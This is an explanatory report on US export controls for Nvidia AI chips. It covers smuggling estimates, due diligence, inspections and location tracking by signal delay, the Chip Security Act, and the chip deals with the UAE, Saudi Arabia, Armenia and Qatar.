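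Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to Singapore. For the October quarter, that would be under $350 million. The other $7.4 billion or so billed to Singapore was for products delivered elsewhere, mostly without passing through Singapore, and the billing figures don't measure how much of it was diverted.

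Singaporean companies could still be involved in diversion despite the low delivery figure. A front company in Singapore can order servers for delivery to Malaysia and send them on to China from there. Those servers would count toward the 22% but not the 1%. The 2025 fraud charges concern this kind of sale, in which the important fact is what the buyer told the supplier.

Customs data can overstate diversion because Malaysia's imports of AI chips include those that Malaysian factories build into servers and export, often to the United States. An analyst who assumes that every imported chip went to a Malaysian data centre will count these exported chips as missing. Bloomberg's comparison for Megaspeed was more reliable because it matched the company's imports against its own data centres, but the result still depended on finding all of those data centres.

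### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), is that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used public evidence, including press investigations of sellers and individual orders. One smuggler had reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million.

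The range is wide because nobody can observe unreported sales. A reporter who finds eight sellers has to guess whether there are ten or a hundred. Sellers also exaggerate their stock, and two may advertise the same servers.

The Financial Times estimated that about $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips went to China in three months of 2025. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the earlier smuggling order, $1 billion would buy 20,000 H100s, though many of the chips sold were newer and more expensive. Cotton cited the estimate in his letter as a sign of how widespread smuggling had become.

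Epoch AI has since estimated the total up to the end of 2025, using evidence both of chips leaving the legal supply chain and of their resale in China. Its median estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This total covers several years and adjusts for each chip's computing power, so it is not directly comparable with the 140,000 chips for 2024.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
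|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | $1 billion of chips | None given |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The investment firm Culper Research makes a much larger claim. *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed* (Zitron, 2026) cites Culper's suggestion that a smuggling network may account for over $43 billion of Nvidia's sales in its 2026 financial year, more than a fifth of the total. Culper is a short seller, meaning it profits when a company's share price falls, so it had a financial interest in a high number.

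The claim is also hard to fit with the other estimates. $43 billion would buy over a million chips at $40,000 each. If most were of the GB200's generation, they would equal about 2.7 million H100s, far above the top of Epoch's range. The figure is easier to believe if it includes chips that Chinese companies use in data centres outside China, but renting those chips was usually legal.

Even on Epoch's median estimate, smuggling is a small part of Nvidia's business, since the chips smuggled over several years amount to less than 3% of the company's output for 2026 alone. The same chips matter a great deal to China because they would have three-quarters of the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Nvidia can therefore describe diversion as marginal, and BIS can treat it as a serious failure of the controls, without either having the quantity wrong.

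Prosecutors have probably found only a fraction of these chips. The New York and Texas cases together involve up to $2.7 billion of hardware. If all of it reached China, it would account for about a tenth of Epoch's median estimate if the chips were all H100s, or about a quarter if they were all of the GB200's generation. Either most smugglers have so far escaped prosecution or the estimate is too high, and there is not yet enough public evidence to tell which.

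## How the location and use of exported chips are checked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can find smuggled chips that prosecutors have missed only if it knows where chips go after the first sale. Since November 2026 it also needs to know who rents them. Sellers can question a buyer before shipment, and inspectors can visit a data centre afterwards. A chip's network replies can show roughly where it is, but not who is using it.

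### Questions before the sale

Due diligence is the seller's own investigation of a buyer. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for AI chips, including these:

- The buyer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or has bought far more since.
- The delivery address is a freight company, a virtual office or somebody's home.
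- The buyer will not say where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also wants sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and to get a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. It recommends that sellers visit the data centre or hire an independent auditor to do so.

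The question about power is one of the most useful, because a substation is hard to fake. BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers. At Colossus 2's 2.2 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts is enough for about 4,500 GB200s. A company that orders 5,000 for a building with a 2-megawatt grid connection would need to explain how it plans to power them.

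Other red flags fit many honest buyers. One is having bought no chips before October 2022, which is true of any Uruguayan start-up founded in 2024. Another is an address in a country where chip exports need a licence, which applies to every buyer in the United Arab Emirates. Sellers still cannot ignore these flags, because BIS could treat poor due diligence as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. A cautious seller may therefore prefer an old customer to a new one in a small market.

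Due diligence works badly against a buyer who lies well, and the seller often never meets the final user, since a chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor and a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. An auditor could pick some chips at random and trace them through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. But smugglers forge documents, so Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work only against less sophisticated smugglers.

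### Visits by US officials

In an end-use check, a US official visits a buyer to see whether the company is real and the goods are where they should be. The visit can take place before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. BIS posts export control officers to US embassies and consulates for this work, and local police sometimes join them, as they did at Megaspeed in June 2025.

The officers need the host government's consent because they have no authority abroad. If it refuses, its companies can face export restrictions. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which bars the buyer from using licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the buyer to the Entity List.

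BIS has few people to carry out these checks. In 2023 it completed more than 1,500 worldwide, then a record, with about a dozen officers abroad. That is around 125 per officer, or one every two working days, although agents from the United States and embassy staff did some of them. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, including aircraft parts and machine tools. A single officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia, which include four of the five countries BIS singled out in November 2026.

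BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald say would still leave BIS short of resources. The request is slightly more than the $400 million that a single order of 5,000 GB200s might cost.

An inspector at a data centre compares the serial numbers on the machines with the export records. Nobody has to read all 5,000. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of noticing nothing is about

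$$(1-m)^n$$

Inspection visits are good at catching large diversions of chips but can easily miss small ones. If 500 of 5,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of detecting that some are gone. If only 50 are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the labels are genuine, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers too. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. They advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them and confirm that the machines work. The most reliable test is to verify a running chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key, although even this shows only that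 the chip was there on the day of the visit.

Two cheaper methods do not require inspectors to travel. In a video inspection, staff carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them which racks to open. The unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed. In the other method, BIS could pick a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to the nearest US embassy. The owner would struggle to meet that deadline if the chips had been diverted to Shenzhen, for example.

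Researchers disagree about the second idea. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and point out that data centres already swap out faulty chips. But according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that neither video nor mail-in inspections were secure enough. An owner might send in a replica with the right serial number, so embassy staff would have to know how to test a chip. A GB200 would also be harder to send in than an H100, because it shares a circuit board with other processors.

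### Location from signal delay

Chips can also help to prove their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), and the signal has to cover the distance twice, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

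$$d_{\max} = \frac{300 \times t}{2} = 150\,t \text{ km}$$

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be across the strait in Johor. If the reply takes 2 ms, the chip is at most 300 km away. No equipment would let a smuggler reply that quickly from the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, because light would need about 13 ms to get there and back.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and every router adds a delay. If a bad connection stretches the reply time from Johor to 30 ms, the maximum distance is 4,500 km, so the measurement cannot rule out that the chip is in Beijing.

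How fast the reply has to be depends on how far the host is from China:

| Location of the server and the data centre | Distance to the Chinese mainland or Hainan | A reply within this time rules both out |
|---|---|---|
| Montevideo | more than 15,000 km | 100 ms |
| Singapore | nearly 2,000 km | 13 ms |
| Hanoi | about 130 km | 0.8 ms |

A chip in Montevideo would pass the test over almost any working connection, but for a chip in Hanoi, the server would have to be very close to the data centre and have an excellent link to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise notes that chips near a restricted country's border may need unusually accurate measurements.

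Several servers can narrow down a chip's position, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports. That is enough to distinguish Johor from China, but not always from Singapore. It is also too coarse to distinguish neighbouring buildings, so a chip could go to a new owner nearby without anyone noticing. GPS would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

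Smugglers can get around the test. Designers might try to make it more accurate by assuming that replies travel at ordinary internet speeds, say 50 km per millisecond of round-trip time. A smuggler with a direct fibre line could get 100 km per millisecond, so a chip 1,000 km away would appear to be 500 km away. Using the speed of light as the limit prevents this, but a smuggler could still cheat the test by taking over the server or extracting the chip's key.

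Disconnecting a chip from the internet is an easy way to avoid a location check. A chip can respond only when it is running and connected, so the check also doesn't work in a warehouse or on a ship. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, but only in those under investigation. A chip that never responds may be in China, broken, or still in its box, so someone has to check in person.

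The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A chip in Johor gives the same reply whether its user is a Malaysian bank or a developer in Hangzhou. BIS needs rental records to enforce the limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, and comparing the customer's declared use with its actual business. Such an audit could catch an operator that rents 400 GB200s to a Shenzhen company under that company's own name, but would be less likely to catch one that rents them to a front company in Dubai.

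CSET still considers signal delay the best method available. Tavenner reports that CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends using signal delay to generate leads and inspections to follow them up.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence program collects technical data from servers and estimates their location from signal delay. It was originally optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

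EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly a quarter of the number at Colossus 2 alone. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. It applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a ministry or an oil company that runs its own chips.

Nvidia also now requires neoclouds to list their clients and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia could combine these lists with its location data to find out much of what BIS wants to know, but it has a conflict of interest because it earns money from every sale. A new compliance chief will report to both Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push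 aims to ‘protect American technology’*. CSET would go further and have an independent company, certified by BIS, run the servers that locate the chips.

### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The original version would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026.

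The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to, or change hands in, any foreign country. The checks would therefore apply in Iceland and Uruguay, even though neither country needs a licence. The department could choose from several mechanisms, including measuring signal delay and periodic on-site inspections.

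Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date could prepare. This is a good objection, although the department could still demand inspections at short notice.

Supporters want to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills. This was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet released the final text.

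| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of chips of the GB200's generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips; limits on remote access by Chinese companies |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron; 150 days for allies to align their own controls |

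### Objections to tracking

Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone turn it off remotely. Software that answers an outside server does give hackers one more thing to attack. Foreign buyers might also worry that a government able to locate their chips would one day want to disable them.

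According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch or anything else that would limit what a chip can do. The location test needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, so it need not access the customer's data. This answers the objection to the present bill, but a later law could be stricter. Without a kill switch, tracking is also less effective, because a smuggled chip keeps working after its owner disconnects it from the internet.

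China's government has encouraged these fears. In July 2025, after US lawmakers called for chip tracking, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing's warnings might sway a ministry in a third country that is deciding where to keep its citizens' health records. The ministry could keep its chips offline if the Commerce Department accepted inspections instead.

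The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking does not suit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. This criticism is fair for chips in transit, but much less so for a cluster that stays in one building for years.

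Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure would come to less than two dollars per chip if Nvidia's entire 2026 output were GB200s. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". Paying people to record where each chip belongs and investigate missing ones will probably cost more than the software and servers.

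### What a small host could gain from checks

A data centre operator that can prove where its chips are has a stronger case for getting more. Validated end users already get easier deliveries in return for inspections, and the draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have rewarded small buyers for accepting monitoring. Nvidia similarly requires cloud companies to join its monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

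Checks are also easier in a small country. If Uruguay had two large AI data centres, one inspector could visit both in a week, and the delay in their replies to a server in Montevideo would easily rule out China. The government could also help in ways that a company cannot, by agreeing in advance to visits at short notice and giving BIS customs records of every AI server that enters or leaves. Those records would cover the time before the chips are running, when signal delay cannot be used to locate them.

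A host would have to let foreign officials into its data centres and might have to reveal who rents its chips, which could put off legitimate customers. It also has no guarantee of a reward, because BIS has not said how many more chips a host could obtain by passing an inspection. A government that offers to allow checks should therefore ask for a specific commitment in return, such as a deadline for licence decisions or approval for a stated number of chips.

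## What the Gulf states and Armenia agreed to in exchange for chips

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Armenia have each obtained a US commitment to a stated number of chips. Exports of advanced AI chips to all four have required a US licence since October 2023. The Gulf states could offer Washington money and cheap energy, but Armenia, a country of three million people, had little of either.

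The governments have published few of the terms. Official announcements and press reports give the number of chips approved far more often than the number delivered.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's first concession was to reduce G42's ties to China. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and US officials feared that American technology might leak to China through it. G42 began phasing out its Chinese hardware in late 2023 and said a few months later that it had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement, worked out with the US and UAE governments, on how G42 would protect and use American technology.

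Microsoft has disclosed more about its chips in the UAE than G42 has. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there under licences from the Biden administration, and that new licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. If Microsoft compared the chips by total processing performance (TPP), the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s.

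The plans grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. Press reports described a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there. The official announcements did not include these figures.

In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. At Colossus 2's costs, matching one gigawatt of the UAE campus would take about $38 billion, and matching all of it about $190 billion. The UAE also agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Two months earlier, it had announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

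G42 received its first large approval on 19 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* confirms that G42 and the Saudi company Humain may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements. The same day, the UAE's ambassador welcomed the decision and pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

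Eight months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring licences for the UAE's most important buyers. Its rule of 10 July 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into Group A:5, which otherwise consists of close US allies and partners. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempted these buyers:

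- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Another company can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. An Emirati bank that wants its own H100s needs that approval or a licence. Controls on particular users still apply under the exemption, so G42 cannot freely rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer.

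G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, but did not explain what that involves. G42 has been exploring the sale of a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips*. The UAE might therefore have to give up control of its leading AI company for the company to keep its easy access to chips.

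No public source gives the total number of chips that have arrived. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts (MW) of Stargate UAE, the campus's main cluster, were still "expected" to operate that year. At 2.2 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, that section alone could hold 65,000 to 90,000 chips.

### Saudi Arabia

On 12 May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh, the Saudi government launched Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman promised to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion that November.

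Humain began building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam before the US had approved the chips for them. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported in August that Humain planned to install 18,000 Nvidia chips, subject to US approval, and to open the sites in the second quarter of 2026. The US gave its approval in November, and by the end of December Humain had received a first shipment of unstated size, according to MEXC's *Humain receives first shipment of fast Nvidia AI chips* (2025). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that AMD's MI355X chips were also running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers by September 2026.

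Humain plans to deploy far more chips than Washington has publicly approved. On the day it received approval for 35,000 chips in November 2025, the company announced that it hoped to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States, The Peninsula reported. In October 2026 it announced a smaller programme of about 27,000 chips and 84 MW, starting before the end of the year (Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). With the 18,000 chips for its first sites, the total would be about 45,000, which exceeds the 35,000 approved, so Humain will probably need another approval to carry out both plans in full.

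An unnamed American customer will use 50 MW of Humain's planned 84 MW of AI computing, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain will keep the rent, but Saudi users and other customers will share the remaining 40%.

Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's easier treatment. It remains outside Group A:5 and has no list of exempt companies. Saudi Arabia has at least as much oil money as the UAE, so money alone does not explain the difference. Washington may have more doubts about the kingdom's links with China. Fortune (2025) noted that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and that the state oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using DeepSeek's models.

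### Armenia

In 2024 an Armenian state university project needed more than six months of talks with the Biden administration to get licences for 64 H100s, according to a former member of parliament who took part in the talks. The chips made up the region's largest supercomputer at the time, according to PAN.am's summary of a Bloomberg article.

The next project was far larger. Firebird, a San Francisco start-up with founders of Armenian origin, announced a $500 million data centre in June 2025 and received a US licence that November. During Vice President JD Vance's visit in February 2026, the company announced a second phase that would bring the project to $4 billion and about 50,000 chips. The US government licensed 41,000 more GB300s for the project, according to *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026). Vance called them "chips that simply do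 not exist in most countries in the world" (Armenpress, *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*).

Armenia's contribution was mainly diplomatic. On 8 August 2025 Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan met Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, at the White House, where their governments initialled a peace agreement after decades of conflict. Armenia also agreed to a transit route across its south linking Azerbaijan with its exclave of Nakhchivan, and American companies would help develop the route. The same day, Armenia and the United States signed a memorandum on semiconductors and AI.

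The Wall Street Journal later reported that US negotiators had promised to approve the chips to bring Armenia into the peace talks. *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal* (Ostiller, 2026) puts the number promised at about 70,000, which is more than the roughly 50,000 in the February announcement and close to what Firebird hopes to have by the end of 2027. People involved in the talks gave Bloomberg a similar account of the promise.

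Armenia's government calls the chips a "peace dividend" and denies that they were the reason for the peace agreement, according to JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips*. The difference between the two is small, because Pashinyan said that he had asked Trump to speed up the approval and had presented it as part of the peace deal (Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project ‘Confidently’ Moving Forward* (2025)). But Armenia had other strong reasons to want peace, including its defeat in Nagorno-Karabakh two years earlier, so the chips may have made the agreement easier to accept without being the deciding reason for it.

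Firebird said it would fund the first phase itself by borrowing and selling shares. It also considered sites with nuclear, hydroelectric and solar power, according to Zartonk Media (2025). Armenia's technical workforce and cheap nuclear energy helped attract the project (Shahrigian, 2025, *Nvidia chips in millions for AI factory in Armenia*). But the planned 300 MW would equal about three-quarters of the output of the country's only nuclear reactor, so the full project will need substantial power from other sources.

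Firebird will reserve a fifth of its capacity for Armenian users and sell the rest to American and other foreign companies. If Firebird reaches 70,000 chips, the Armenian share will be 14,000, over two hundred times as many as the university got in 2024. But Armenians will be customers of an American company, and the public record does not show what they will pay or who will decide which of them get access.

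The first site opened in Hrazdan in August 2026. Its specification lists 6,144 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to roughly 14,000 H100s. When the site opened, however, *Հայաստանում բացվել է Firebird-ի Արհեստական բանականության գործարանը* (Լազարյան) reported only that it had more than 1,000 graphics processors and would employ about 100 specialists in its first phase. Firebird may have been installing the chips in stages.

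### Qatar and Kazakhstan

Qatar got the largest published commitment on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centres in Qatar. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

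The department presented the deal as a follow-up to an economic partnership of May 2025 worth "at least $1.2 trillion". That figure is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output and includes trade as well as investment, so it should not be read as a cash debt. The department announced no deliveries. It has agreed to authorise exports over more than two years, so it can slow them if it is dissatisfied with Qatar.

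Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes Qatar's order as larger than the 35,000 chips approved for each of its neighbours. That is true of the 2025 approvals, but the UAE's exempt buyers have had no published limit since July 2026. The article also covers Nvidia's plan for more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030, a different arrangement because Israeli buyers do not need a licence based on their location.

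In June 2026 Kazakhstan signed a $10 billion agreement with the company Firebird for a "Data Center Valley", according to The Next Web, but it has so far agreed no terms with the US government. Its deputy prime minister attended the opening in Armenia two months later. The chips will need a US licence because Kazakhstan is in Country Group D:1, and neither Kazakhstan nor Firebird has announced one.

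### The approvals and the old quota

The AI Diffusion Rule's quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP. At about 60,000 TPP per GB300, the approval for G42 was worth

$$35{,}000 \times 60{,}000 = 2.1 \text{ billion TPP}$$

or 2.7 times the quota. The table makes the same calculation for the other approvals and treats all the chips as GB300s. Qatar will probably receive some newer and faster ones.

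| Approval | Chips | TPP (billions) | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the old country quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.1 | 133,000 | 2.7 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.1 | 133,000 | 2.7 |
| Firebird's second phase, February 2026 | 41,000 | 2.5 | 156,000 | 3.1 |
| QAI, through 2028 | 100,000 | 6 | 380,000 | 7.6 |
| American companies in Qatar, through 2028 | 200,000 | 12 | 760,000 | 15 |

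Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two accelerators. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, the figures for G42 and Humain double.

Comparing the 2025 approvals with the quota makes them look more generous than they were, because a Gulf company approved as a national validated end user would have had a separate ceiling of about 1.6 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 2.7 billion by the second quarter of 2026. G42's 2.1 billion would have been over the first ceiling but under the second. The Biden administration might have refused G42 that status, but its rule did not require applicants to invest in the United States.

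The US government licensed more chips for Firebird's second phase in Armenia than for Humain in Saudi Arabia, although Saudi Arabia has more than ten times Armenia's population and a far larger economy. This is partly because Firebird is an American company, so the license did not give an Armenian company control of 41,000 chips.

### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The United States has also created two broader schemes for spreading American AI among friendly countries, but neither gives a host country a right to chips.

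President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. The Commerce Department selects proposals, and the winners can get diplomatic help and federal support such as loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk. A foreign government cannot enter the programme by itself, so it has to persuade a group of companies to include it in a proposal.

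The programme could make a data centre cheaper for a country like Uruguay, since a loan guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing. Trump's order still requires the companies to comply with US export controls, so a country that already needs a licence would have to win approval twice, once for the package and once for the chips.

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Governments join by signing a declaration in which they promise to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology and look for joint projects. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no chip quotas or licence exemptions. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed at the start, and Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026.

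There is little evidence that joining Pax Silica helped Qatar and the UAE get the chips they have since obtained. The Commerce Department did not mention the group in the July rule or the Qatar announcement, and G42, Humain and Firebird had all received approvals before it existed. Singapore was a founding member, but less than a year later BIS required licences for chips going there. Membership may still give a government useful contacts in Washington.

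### The dispute over the deals

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that countries with money and power will build data centres anyway. They say the United States gains if those countries use American chips, because American companies earn the revenue, local developers learn American software, and the hosts need US goodwill to get spare parts and the next generation of chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of a wider "compute diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent for later exports.

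The argument that selling chips gives Washington influence is stronger than the argument that it keeps buyers from turning to China. Huawei has too few chips to supply a 5-gigawatt campus, so for the next few years Washington could refuse a Gulf state's largest orders without losing them to China. It can therefore ask for a great deal in return for chips, and G42's break with its Chinese suppliers shows that it has sometimes succeeded.

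Critics fear that chips or the models trained on them will reach China. The best-known smuggling cases ran through South-East Asia, and none of the main prosecutions concerns a Gulf data centre. This is only mildly reassuring, because few advanced chips had reached the Gulf when most of those cases began. Remote access by Chinese customers may be the greater risk. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that G42's licences were contentious partly because the company might serve such customers.

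Exempting G42 from licences also means that several departments no longer review its large orders. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new arrangement allows no debate within the administration. The expiry date in April 2027 gives Washington one opportunity to reconsider, but a decision about G42's ownership is a clumsy way to deal with a doubtful shipment.

A second objection is that the host governments could demand computing power for surveillance or press local staff to copy a model's weights, even if no chip ever left the Gulf. The hosts are monarchies without free national elections, and a government that controls the land, the power supply and the police has some leverage over a data centre, whoever owns it. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have about five times the electrical capacity of Colossus 2, would also be within range of Iranian missiles.

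American ownership reduces these dangers. Amazon or Microsoft can refuse a customer, shut down a service remotely and move its most valuable models elsewhere. A host that seized a site would also lose its supply of new chips. But the seized chips would keep working for years, so the threat of losing new supplies might not deter a government in a crisis.

In the third dispute, Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In the July rule, BIS promised to favourably review licence applications from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. This creates a conflict of interest, which makes BIS's stated reasons for the rule harder to accept on trust while the security terms remain secret. The purchase does not prove that the Trump administration sold access to chips.

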